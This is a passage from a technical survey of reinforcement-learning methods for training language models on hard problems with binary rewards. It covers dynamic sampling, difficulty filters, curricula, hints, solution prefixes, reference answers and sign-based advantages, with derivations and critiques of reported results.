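Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They prove that dynamic sampling enlarges the average advantages of correct and incorrect rollouts by different factors. It keeps an incorrect rollout only if at least one other rollout in the group is correct, which divides the incorrect rollout's average advantage by the probability of that happening. With $p=0.01$ and groups of 16, this probability is $1-0.99^{15}\approx 0.14$, so the average penalty becomes about seven times as large. For a correct rollout, the divisor is the probability that at least one other rollout fails, which is practically 1 on a hard problem, so the average advantage hardly changes. They infer that on hard problems the model mostly learns to avoid the failures it sampled, instead of learning from the rare successes.

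The theorem is right, but the inference doesn't follow, because these are averages per rollout. Of 100 groups of 16 rollouts at $p=0.01$, about 85 are all-fail, and most of the other 15 contain one success. The advantages in those 15 groups are the same whether or not the trainer keeps the other 85. Discarding the 85 removes 1,360 failures with zero advantage from the average, so the average penalty per failure goes up sevenfold. Within each group, the positive and negative advantages still add up to zero.

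Their remedy is to double the advantages of correct rollouts in groups where fewer than half are correct. For any one problem, the average update still points along $\nabla p$, but hard problems get nearly twice the weight. On seven mathematics benchmarks, their method beat DAPO and the other methods they tried by about five percentage points on average, with both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The gain may show that extra weight on hard problems helps, but it doesn't show that dynamic sampling had reduced their weight.

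### Changes that do alter the weights

The cancellation depends on drawing a *new* problem after an all-fail group. If the trainer instead resamples the same problem until it gets a usable group, every problem supplies one and $u_x$ no longer cancels. This multiplies the problem's weight by $1/u_x$, which is 6.7 at $p=0.01$ and 63 at $p=0.001$. For hard problems without standard-deviation scaling, $g_x$ is roughly $\nabla p$ and $u_x$ is roughly $Gp$, so the update is roughly proportional to $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$. The trainer therefore maximises the average logarithm of the success rate on those problems instead of the average success rate.

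*Reinforce-Ada* deliberately gives hard problems more rollouts so that they supply a signal more often, but the extra rollouts take computing time. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that methods of this kind need fewer updates, but each update takes longer.

Permanently removing problems has the opposite effect, because it sets their weight to zero. If the trainer removed each problem after one all-fail group of 16, it would remove 85% of the problems with $p=0.01$ and even 19% of those with $p=0.1$.

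Implementation details can also disturb the cancellation:

- **Length.** *DAPO* divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch. In a large batch this is nearly a common factor. In a small batch, one group with very long answers noticeably reduces the weight of all the others.
- **Speed.** Some trainers start the update as soon as enough groups have finished. Problems with short answers finish first, and hard problems often need long ones, so hard problems lose weight.
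- **Other terms in the loss.** The KL penalty acts on all-fail groups as well, so discarding them weakens it. *DAPO* avoids this by leaving the penalty out.
- **Other rewards.** *DAPO* discards groups according to how many answers are correct, not according to whether the rewards differ. It also subtracts points for very long answers, so some of the all-fail groups that it discards would have had nonzero advantages.

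The last detail matters for partial credit. A trainer that combines the test pass rate with *DAPO*'s rule would throw away every all-fail group, including those to which partial credit had just given a signal. It would have to check for equal rewards instead. (On the other hand, discarding all-fail groups is a protection if the extra reward is harmful. It largely prevented the collapse of Wang's household agents.)

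### What dynamic sampling costs and gains

*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. The test has 30 competition problems, and the model attempted each one 32 times. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and four other changes, added one at a time, brought the score to 42% before dynamic sampling. Without those four changes, dynamic sampling might add more or less than eight points.

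The paper also states that dynamic sampling hardly affected total training time. When a trainer waits for all answers before each update, the few longest answers determine the wait, so extra shorter ones add little. The model also reached the same score in fewer updates.

In the tool-calling experiments, however, Liu and colleagues observed that dynamic sampling significantly increased training time. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 212 seconds per step with DAPO and 122 with GRPO, of which generating rollouts took 192 and 104 seconds. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends partly on how long processors sit idle waiting for the longest answers, and so on the model, the task and the hardware.

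### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling discovers that a group is useless only after generating it. Several newer methods try to predict this.

Zhao and colleagues' method, DEPO, uses a small language model to estimate the main model's success rate from the question. The estimator is a version of BERT, an older model built for analysing text rather than generating it. It is trained on the results of ordinary GRPO groups during the first 100 updates. After that, the trainer samples only problems with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and continues to train the estimator on their results. About 41% of the candidate problems fell outside this range.

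The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after 1,000 updates, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

DEPO gets most of DAPO's gain with about as much compute as plain GRPO. The method in the last row has the highest accuracy and uses 41% less compute than DAPO. However, Zhao and colleagues don't report DAPO's other changes without any filter, so those changes might account for much of its 40.3% accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO's lead over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training set. It was smallest on the set where most problems were already medium difficulty.

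Unlike dynamic sampling, DEPO changes the weights of the problems. In its groups of eight, a problem with $p=0.1$ would produce a usable group 57% of the time, but the filter excludes it if the prediction is accurate. An excluded problem produces no new results to correct the estimate, so it can return only if results on other problems change the estimator's prediction.

Zheng and colleagues use each problem's own record instead. They found that over 90% of the zero-advantage problems in one pass through the data had already been zero-advantage in an earlier pass. Their method, GRESO, therefore skips a problem with probability

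$$1-p_e^{\,z},$$

where $z$ is the number of zero-advantage groups the problem has produced in a row, and $p_e$ is a number below 1 that controls how often the trainer comes back to it. Compared with dynamic sampling, GRESO made generation up to 2.4 times as fast and training as a whole up to twice as fast, without reducing accuracy. The published version of the paper reports tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

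They skip problems at random rather than removing them, because about 20% of the problems that had given zero advantage later became usable again. But a problem that keeps failing can still be skipped on most passes. If $p_e$ were 0.5, the trainer would sample a problem with five all-fail groups in a row only once in 32 passes on average. Over ten passes, a problem that always failed would get about three groups instead of ten. With 16 rollouts per group and $p=0.001$, that lowers the chance of finding a success from 15% to about 5%.

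A filter can avoid this by skipping only problems that the model always solves. Liu and colleagues took this approach for tool-calling, where only about 20% of problems gave any signal and many of the others were all-correct. A problem that was all-correct in one pass usually stayed so in the next, with a probability above 0.8 for single requests and above 0.9 for conversations. Skipping these problems temporarily and updating on only some of the rollouts reached the same performance 1.7 and 2.6 times as fast. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also keeps hard problems available. It usually picks the problem with the highest predicted usefulness, but occasionally picks one at random.

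*ThinkPrior* (2026) notes that a method that predicts from past results has to run rollouts on problems at the start of training before it can choose among them. Even so, the predictor in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) matched dynamic sampling while using only 31–34% as many rollouts.

The effect on final accuracy is less consistent. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested a rule that scores 24 candidate problems and selects for training the eight with predicted success rates closest to one half. The rule improved accuracy on two of six models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both gains held up in new runs. Choosing eight of the 24 at random gave no gain, so the improvement on those two models came from the rule's choice of problems.

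### Filtering doesn't solve a hard problem

None of these filters changes what happens when the model attempts a problem that it always fails. Dynamic sampling uses a group only if it contains a success, so it can't help produce the first success on that problem. It does sample more groups per update, which gives every problem more attempts, but each attempt takes as much compute as before. A filter that skips hard problems gives them fewer attempts.

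Filtering can still help indirectly, through the shared weights, if the model learns faster from the problems it sometimes solves. Many of the problems in GRESO's 20% probably became usable this way, though some will previously have been all-correct, or all-fail only by bad luck. Filtering helps this way only if the training set has suitable easier problems or somebody adds them.

### A graph task with no rewards

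*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on a task that a model always failed. The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run outward from a central node. The prompt lists the connections, the central node and the end of one branch, and the model has to write out the path from the central node to that end. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of length 10.

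The task is easy to solve by following each branch to its end until the right one turns up. It requires no outside knowledge, and a program can generate graphs of any size. A model that guessed a branch at random and followed it without a mistake would be right about one time in ten. The model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, apparently couldn't even follow a single branch reliably.

Prakash and Buvanesh first trained it on the hard graphs alone, with four methods:

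- **Dr. GRPO**, with groups of five and a binary reward.
- **VinePPO**, which scores each step of an answer by how much it raises the chance of success. To estimate this chance, the trainer lets the model continue several times from the points before and after the step.
- **Progress rewards**, which do the same but use a second model, the *prover*, to write the continuations.
- **Best-of-N training**, which rewards the model for getting at least one of $N$ answers right and so encourages it to vary its answers.

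All four ended with a success rate of zero. The runs had a limit of 24 hours on four H100 GPUs or 1,000 updates, whichever came first. VinePPO and progress rewards take about five times as long per update, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained them about five times longer, with the same result.

The researchers had to write their own versions of several methods, but faulty code is an unlikely explanation because all four methods worked on a much easier task. That task had three branches of length 3, and the model initially solved it about 20% of the time. On this task, VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO.

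### Step rewards that depend on success

VinePPO and progress rewards are meant to give a signal at every step, but they get it from the same binary reward. If $V$ is the share of continuations that succeed, a step earns

$$A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step}).$$

When no continuation succeeds, both values are zero, and so is every step's advantage. For example, with three continuations from each point and a success rate of 0.001, $V$ would be zero 99.7% of the time. The extra continuations are then little more than extra attempts at the problem.

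Scores from tests don't have this weakness. Tests run the failed program, so they can give two failures different scores even if the model never writes a correct one. An equivalent for the graph task would be credit for each valid connection in the path. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't try this kind of reward, so their result isn't evidence against partial credit in general.

A stronger prover can supply continuations that succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two. The first, a copy of the model trained on graphs with five branches of length 5, solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The second, trained on a mixture of those graphs and hard ones, solved about 85%. The two provers produced nonzero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively. The model trained with their help still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

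Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a model that can't continue from it.

The provers may also have been too strong. Each estimate of $V$ counted the best of four continuations. If one attempt succeeds 65% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of four succeeds 98% of the time. $V$ then starts close to 1, so a step can lower it but hardly raise it. In a wrong answer, $V$ ends at zero, and the step advantages add up to nearly −1. The model would mainly have received penalties. Prakash and Buvanesh blame large penalties for similar degenerate text in best-of-N training, but they didn't test whether penalties caused it here.

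### Which easier graphs helped

They then returned to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data. Each mixture contained equal numbers of graphs of each type:

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Learned the hard task? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | Yes |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No |
| 5 branches of length 2 | No |
| All three of these | Yes |

The training reward in the two failed runs levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easier half of the graphs and none of the others. When the easier graphs had short branches, the model could read the answer directly from the list of connections, and it never learned to go back and try another branch. When they had two branches, it learned to explore only two before answering.

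Exploring only two of the ten branches can't be the whole explanation, because the model would still have found the right one a fifth of the time, which would have been plenty for Dr. GRPO to learn from. The model presumably also failed to follow branches of length 10.

The first prover gives the clearest evidence of transfer. It had trained only on smaller graphs, with five branches of length 5, yet it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. At that success rate, 88% of groups of five contain both successes and failures, so missing rewards were no longer the obstacle on the hard task.

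It would have been difficult to predict which graphs would work, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding all the easier versions one has. In their mixture of all four types, the training reward reached 1.0, so the two unhelpful types did no lasting harm, although they took up half of the rollouts.

Adding easier problems changes how much of the training goes to each problem but, unlike partial credit, still rewards only correct answers. The model can still learn a habit that works only on the easy problems, as it did with two branches, but that habit gets no reward on the hard ones.

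Prakash and Buvanesh acknowledge that their evidence comes from one small model and one type of task. Graph problems also suit this approach unusually well, because the same procedure solves every size. It isn't obvious what a smaller version of a hard proof or a large software task would be. In DELTA, two intermediate families of puzzles were about equally hard, but only the one that resembled the target task helped.

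### Curricula that adjust themselves

If a program can generate problems at any difficulty, the trainer can adjust the difficulty as the model improves. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple rule:

$$d_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(d_t + \beta(a_t - \tau),\; 0,\; D\big).$$

Here $d_t$ is the difficulty level at step $t$, $a_t$ is the share of successful rollouts and $\tau$ is the target for that share. The constant $\beta$ sets how fast the level changes, and $\operatorname{clip}$ keeps it between 0 and the maximum $D$. With $\beta=2$ and $\tau=0.5$, an all-fail result lowers the difficulty by one level and an all-correct result raises it by one. An all-fail group is therefore useful even without partial credit, because it makes the next problem easier.

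With 16 rollouts, any success rate between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a usable group at least 97% of the time, so the exact target matters little for avoiding zero-advantage groups. The rule can't help if the model fails even at the lowest level, so the trainer temporarily drops a type of problem after five steps without a success.

*DeliveryGym* (2026) tested whether adapting the curriculum during training helps. It trains agents to work as couriers in a simulated city, and the adaptive version gives them more practice on whatever they currently do badly, such as finding a way around obstacles. After 100 updates, their income was 18% higher than with uniform practice, 10% higher than with extra practice on the initial weaknesses only, and 14% higher than with extra practice on skills chosen at random. The last two comparisons used the same amount of targeted practice, so the gain came from aiming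 it at current weaknesses. However, income is a graded reward, so the experiment doesn't show what a curriculum does for a model that gets no reward at all.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) is closer to that case. It rewrites hard reasoning problems into easier versions and moves to harder versions as the model learns. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, which left more than 80% unsolved, but earlier papers had reported only 1–4% for their methods. The size of that gap is uncertain because the models and problems may differ between the papers. Rewriting the original problems avoids the main difficulty of the graph experiment, which was finding an easier task that teaches the right skill.

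## Hints and reference solutions

*Cog-DRIFT* makes a hard problem easier by rewriting it. A trainer can also keep the problem unchanged and supply part or all of a solution, by putting a hint in the prompt, having the model continue the opening of a known solution, or adding a complete reference answer to the group. The reward can stay binary, so a wrong answer never earns credit. But the success that gives the group a signal then comes from a different prompt or from text the model didn't write, and learning from it might not raise $p$, the success rate on the original problem.

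### Hints when every rollout fails

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, give hints only after the model has failed without them. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turns each problem's worked solution into hints at three levels: the concept or formula needed, an outline of the plan, and a concrete calculation step. Training then runs like this:

1. For the first 15% of training steps, the model gets no hints. Some early failures come from things like an unfamiliar answer format, which the model soon overcomes by itself.
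2. After that, if every rollout in a group fails, the trainer adds a hint to the prompt and samples again. It starts with the most abstract hint and reveals a little more each time.
3. It stops at the first correct answer.
4. That answer replaces a random failure in the group, and the trainer computes the advantages as usual.

The hinted answer then gets the same advantage as any answer that is the only correct one in its group, which is +2.65 in a group of eight. The trainer gives a hint only when every unaided rollout fails, so the hints stop once the model starts solving the problem on its own.

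*Scaf-GRPO* describes this as on-policy, which is true for the hinted prompt, since the current model wrote the hinted answer and the update treats it as an answer to that prompt. On the plain prompt, the update contains only penalties. The positive part of the update raises the success rate with the hint, $p_h$, and a model could achieve this just by getting better at using hints.

The alternative is to treat the hinted answer as if the model had written it for the plain prompt. This would train the model to answer without the hint, but the answer may be very unlikely under the plain prompt, and Zhang and colleagues found that training became unstable.

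They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems from which they had removed the easiest. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, with one attempt per problem and no hints:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.2% |
| Concrete hints only | 48.4% |
| Each hint revealed all at once | 47.7% |
| Full method | 50.9% |

Three quarters of the 5.7-point gain over GRPO comes from three benchmarks that have only 30 or 40 problems each but count as much as the larger ones. On those three combined, the full method solved ten more problems than GRPO, so the gain is less solid than it looks. Still, the full method beat GRPO on average for all five models tested, by 2.7 to 5.7 points.

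Starting the hints at the first step lowered the average by 9.2%, to about 46%, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as dependence on hints. They also counted how often the model went from needing a hint on a problem to solving it unaided. This happened 483 times over 300 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model. Under plain GRPO, the model went from complete failure to success 434 times, so it might have learned to solve many of the hinted problems without hints. The gap was much wider for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 2,670 with hints and 1,123 under plain GRPO.

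Two other methods also use hints. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) lets the model write its own hints and reports higher pass@k, with further gains when a stronger model writes them. It also finds that hints work best when they are abstract and given only on problems the model can't solve alone. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) scores the steps of a solution by how much they help, gives the most helpful ones as hints, and gradually removes them during training.

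### Continuing a known solution

A trainer can also give the model the opening of a correct solution, called a prefix. *QuestA* (2025) adds a partial solution to each question, and *BREAD* (2025) starts rollouts from points within an expert's solution. The most informative comparison comes from Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*. For each hard problem, they take a human-written solution and proceed as follows:

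1. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and let the untrained model try to finish from each.
2. Keep the shortest prefix from which it succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of plain problems and problems with their prefix, along with an instruction to build on it.

The prefix stays the same throughout training. Nothing needs to be withdrawn, because half of the prompts never had any help.

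It is not obvious that this should help on the plain problems. Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the model opens its answer with the text $z$, and $p_z$ its success rate from there. Over all openings of a given length,

$$p = \sum_z \pi(z)\,p_z .$$

Suppose the known opening $z^*$ has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.3. Then $\pi(z^*)$ is about $10^{-105}$, and raising $p_{z^*}$ from zero to one adds practically nothing to $p$. Any improvement from practice with $z^*$ must therefore come through the shared weights, either by improving the model's continuations of openings it does write or by leading it to choose better openings.

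Qu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. All figures below are for plain prompts. HMMT is a difficult mathematics contest whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
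| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard problems, with and without prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| Hard problems, with and without prefixes, and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

Prefixes added only two points to pass@1 on the hard problems but nearly ten to pass@16, or about 25 problems. One would expect this pattern if the model had begun to solve new problems occasionally, rather than becoming more reliable on a few.

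Plain GRPO did surprisingly well on problems selected for repeated failure. But the untrained model's success rate on them averaged 0.57%, and at that rate it would fail 128 attempts in a row on a problem 48% of the time. The model could therefore already solve some of the problems on rare attempts, and GRPO could find those successes by itself.

Easy problems hurt here, unlike in the graph experiment. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training tends to keep improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the others. Hard problems also made up a smaller share of the data, but that was equally true in the run with prefixes, which lost little.

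### Evidence that the help transfers

The runs above also trained on plain problems, so the prefixes might only have supplemented that training. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on problems with prefixes, and accuracy on the plain versions still rose. When the prefixes were moderately long, accuracy improved first at similar lengths, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix at all. With only very long prefixes, the transfer took more steps but was still measurable after 800.

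In the full method, PrefixRL, the model attempts each problem until it produces one correct solution, so no human has to write one. The trainer cuts that solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of its length, and trains on the three resulting prompts plus the plain problem. It masks the gradient on the prefix, so the model learns to continue the prefix but not to write it.

When PrefixRL finds a rare correct answer, it uses prefixes of that answer as starting points for the rest of the run. Under GRPO, a correct answer that turns up once in 1,000 attempts contributes to only one update.

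In their main experiment, Setlur and colleagues used a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to reason at length, and 1,000 mathematics problems with no success in 512 attempts. The strongest baseline fine-tuned the model on the same correct solutions before reinforcement learning. At equal compute, their method's final accuracy on the plain training problems was 45 points higher than this baseline's. On AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, its pass@1 was 12% higher, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts, to 18 points at pass@8 and 28 at pass@64.

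Setlur and colleagues also prove that any model that maximises the combined objective, with and without prefixes, maximises accuracy on the plain problems. The proof assumes that some achievable model reproduces every known solution with certainty. Such a model scores perfectly with and without prefixes, so the two goals can't conflict at the optimum. Like the similar guarantee for partial credit, this one doesn't cover the imperfect models that occur during training, and Setlur and colleagues note that the gradients differ from those of ordinary training.

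Whether practice with a prefix transfers to problems without one depends on how the model uses the prefix. In one experiment, Qu and colleagues told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing any of the given text. It then did better with prefixes and worse without them. Under the normal instruction, the model often restates and re-examines the given steps. Qu and colleagues argue that this also gives it practice on the early part of the solution, which it needs when it starts without a prefix.

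### A complete answer in the group

The third kind of help adds a finished solution to the model's own attempts. Suppose all eight rollouts fail and the trainer adds a correct reference answer with a reward of 1. The nine rewards have a mean of 1/9 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}/9 \approx 0.31$, so

$$\hat A_{\text{reference}} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83, \qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{8}} \approx -0.35 .$$

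Adding a reference solution to an all-fail group restores a training signal that points toward a correct answer. But the model didn't write that solution, so the usual argument that GRPO follows $\nabla p$ no longer applies.

The standard correction is an importance ratio. If the reference's author writes answer $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$ and the model writes it with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, then

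$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,s(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,s(y)\big],$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage and $s(y)$ the gradient of the answer's log-probability under the model. This holds for a fixed baseline, provided that the author could write anything the model could. The ratio gives less weight to answers that the author writes more often than the model does.

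If the trainer ignores the ratio, the reference solution contributes $\hat A_{\text{reference}}$ times the gradient of its log-probability to the update. This is supervised training on the reference solution, weighted by the advantage. The model learns to imitate the whole text, including a style of reasoning it may be unable to sustain.

With the exact ratio, the reference has almost no effect. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so if the model gives each token half the probability that the author does, a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of about $10^{-301}$. The correction is working as it should, because $\nabla p$ is close to zero on a problem that the model almost never solves, and an unbiased estimate has to average to $\nabla p$. A reference answer can therefore speed up learning only if the trainer accepts some bias.

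Most trainers instead apply a separate ratio to each token and clip extreme values. This avoids the vanishing product but makes the estimate biased. When Setlur and colleagues added correct solutions to all-fail groups in this way, some token ratios were around 0.001, which shrank the useful part of the gradient. The gradients were also noisy, and later in training they spiked and the reward collapsed.

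### LUFFY's weights

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, chose a different compromise for their method, LUFFY. Each group contains seven rollouts from the model and one solution by DeepSeek-R1. The reference is always present, whether or not the model fails, but its influence fades. The trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if $k$ of the model's seven rollouts are correct, the reference's advantage is

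$$1 - \frac{k+1}{8} = \frac{7-k}{8}.$$

It falls from 0.875 in an all-fail group to zero when the model always succeeds.

LUFFY sets the teacher's probability for every token to 1 in the importance ratio. This avoids calculating that probability, which is awkward when the teacher and the model being trained split text into tokens differently. The ratio is then the trained model's own probability $x$ for the token, and each token's gradient is multiplied by $x$. The model therefore learns mostly from tokens it was already likely to write. Its output became predictable much faster than under ordinary training, which limits exploration.

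To counter this, LUFFY replaces the ratio $x$ with $x/(x+0.1)$. The weight on the gradient of a token's log-probability becomes $0.1x/(x+0.1)^2$:

| Model's probability for the token | Ratio ignored | Ratio $x$ | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The largest weight now goes to tokens that are possible but unlikely under the model. Very unlikely tokens still get little weight, which limits how strongly the update pushes the model toward text it would rarely generate. The weights are a design choice, though, and don't correct the bias.

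Yan and colleagues report that LUFFY gained an average of more than 6.4 points on six mathematics benchmarks over earlier methods, which learned only from the model's own answers. LUFFY could also train Llama-3.1-8B on data too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. Later comparisons are less favourable. In the *Scaf-GRPO* experiments, LUFFY averaged 46.6%, only 1.4 points above GRPO. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, PrefixRL beat it by more than ten points. Qu and colleagues couldn't get it to train stably on human-written solutions. All three groups were promoting a competing method, so they may have put less effort into tuning LUFFY than their own method.

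Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model directly on the human solutions to the hard problems. The model then solved 2.0% of these problems at pass@1 and 12.4% at pass@16, far below plain GRPO. The same solutions had improved training when the model only had to continue them. Human solutions tend to be short and skip the checking and backtracking that a reasoning model relies on, so they can be useful hints and still be poor examples for the model to imitate.

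### When the answer is a single label

Imitation does less harm when there is no style to imitate. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EmoGavel*, train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which can process video and sound, to judge which of two descriptions better captures a person's emotions in a clip. The answer is one of two labels. If all four sampled answers are wrong, the trainer appends the correct label and assigns the advantages directly. With $p$ as the model's probability for the correct label,

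$$u = 1 - p, \qquad \hat A_{\text{correct}} = +u, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = -u .$$

A model that is confidently wrong gets a larger correction than one that is unsure. At $p = 0.2$, the correct label gets +0.8 and each wrong answer gets −0.8.

With only two possible answers, the gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla p/p$ for the correct one and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for the wrong one. Before any clipping or KL penalty, the five answers together contribute

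$$u\,\frac{\nabla p}{p} + 4u\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p} + 4\right)\nabla p .$$

The step points exactly along $\nabla p$, so for each example the reference changes only the size of the update, giving extra weight to examples the model gets wrong. The first term in the brackets comes from the reference, and the 4 comes from the penalties. They are equal at $p = 0.2$, but at $p = 0.01$ the reference term is 99, so it accounts for nearly all of the update when the model is confidently wrong.

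With the rest of the method in place, this rescue raised the score from 78.9% to 79.8% on ordinary pairs of descriptions, and from 85.6% to 88.2% on pairs in which one description contained a planted error. Without another part of the method, which withholds credit for locating the error when the label is wrong, the gains were only about 0.6 points each. Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. The method wouldn't apply directly to long solutions, where the gradient of a reference answer mixes the key idea with everything else in the text.

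### The given method and other methods

Hints and prefixes improve exploration by making correct answers easier for the model to find, but the model may learn only the method it was shown. Setlur and colleagues tested for this by training on prefixes of a single solution and tracking which theorems the model mentioned. At first, about 90% of its continuations used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the prefixes mentioned. That share fell steadily during training, while another approach, initially used in under 2% of answers, became more common. The same shift appeared when the model answered the problem without a prefix. The model was evidently not just copying the prefix, although this analysis covers only two problems and identifies methods by keywords.

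Training on complete solutions left the model's answers less varied than PrefixRL did. After Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but reduced pass@64 after about 100 updates. PrefixRL also lowered the share of all-fail groups on problems without a prefix, which is the most direct sign that training with prefixes had improved exploration without them.

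The content of the help also matters. In another test, Setlur and colleagues put a different problem and its solution in the prompt. When the two problems shared a strategy, training raised pass@4 on the target problem to 63%, versus 18% from training on the target alone. An unrelated problem gave no such benefit.

### What the help costs

Partial scoring takes computing time to run tests on every rollout, but the tests usually exist already and nobody has to know a solution. A hint or prefix can be reused throughout training, but preparing it requires a solution and often extra sampling to find out how much help the model needs.

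In mathematics, a useful partial score is hard to find, but many collections include human solutions, so prefixes are easy to get. Written hints take more work, because a strong model has to produce them for each problem. In *Scaf-GRPO*, hints from DeepSeek-R1 led to 4% higher accuracy than hints from a weaker model. The extra sampling was manageable, since the trainer needed hints for only 17.4% of the samples. The run reached its best result after about 12 hours, compared with 13 for plain GRPO, not counting the time spent writing hints.

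PrefixRL needs no outside solutions, but finding its own takes a lot of sampling. The model had already failed each of the 1,000 problems 512 times, which makes more than half a million failed rollouts before the first prefix. Setlur and colleagues report that, even counting the compute used to find the solutions, PrefixRL reached the strongest baseline's accuracy with half the compute. Solutions from a different model, Qwen3-4B, worked about as well and took less sampling to obtain.

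In *Stable-MM-R1*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model hints on visual reasoning problems it had failed 16 times. Only about 30% of the problems became usable, and some of those may just have needed more attempts. To choose the kind of hint, they replaced each picture with an accurate description. If the model then succeeded, it got a hint about what the picture showed, and otherwise it got a key reasoning step. A commercial model wrote the hints.

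## Penalising failed answers without a finer reward

Hints and reference solutions require extra sampling or a solution from another source. A simpler remedy needs neither: it keeps the all-fail group as it is and makes every answer in it less likely. The reward stays binary, and the trainer changes only the advantage. CoRPO also penalises every answer in such a group, but by amounts that depend on a finer score. Without that score, the update contains no information about which answer came closest.

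### The Sign advantage

Nie and colleagues analyse the simplest version, which they call the Sign advantage. With a binary reward $r$,

$$A = 2r - 1,$$

so a correct rollout gets +1 and an incorrect one gets −1, whatever the rest of the group did. This amounts to using a fixed baseline of 0.5 instead of the group's mean and doubling the result.

Let $q = 1-p$ be the probability that a rollout fails. Over incorrect rollouts, the gradient $s_i$ of the log-probability averages $-\nabla p/q$, so an advantage of −1 turns it into $+\nabla p/q$. All $G$ rollouts fail with probability $q^G$. On average, all-fail groups therefore contribute

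$$q^G\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{q} = q^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big(1-q^G\big).$$

The sign is positive, so the penalties raise the success rate on average. Nie and colleagues' theorem has a minus sign because it gives the gradient of a loss, which training reduces. The right-hand side is $1/G$ times the gradient of pass@$G$, and they present the result as ascent on pass@$G$. For a single problem, this is the same goal as raising the success rate $p$, because pass@$k$ rises with $p$ for every $k$.

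As with CoRPO, the fixed baseline drops out when the update is averaged over all groups. The average update is then $2\,\nabla p$, so the fixed baseline is as unbiased as the group's mean, and halving the learning rate removes the factor of two. At $p=0.01$ and $G=8$, all-fail groups supply 47% of this average update. They supply none of Dr. GRPO's average update, which still points in the same direction.

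A fixed baseline of 0.5 makes the update noisier than a baseline equal to the success rate $p$, except at $p=0.5$, where the two are the same. If the gradients of correct and incorrect rollouts are about equally large, the variance of the update is proportional to the average squared advantage. This average is $p(1-p)$ when the baseline equals the success rate, and always 0.25 (before the doubling) when the baseline is 0.5. At $p=0.01$, the fixed baseline therefore needs about 25 times as many rollouts for an equally precise update, and at $p=0.001$ about 250 times as many.

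If $p$ is exactly zero, every answer the model can write gets −1, so the average update is zero. The model still changes after each group, but only at random.

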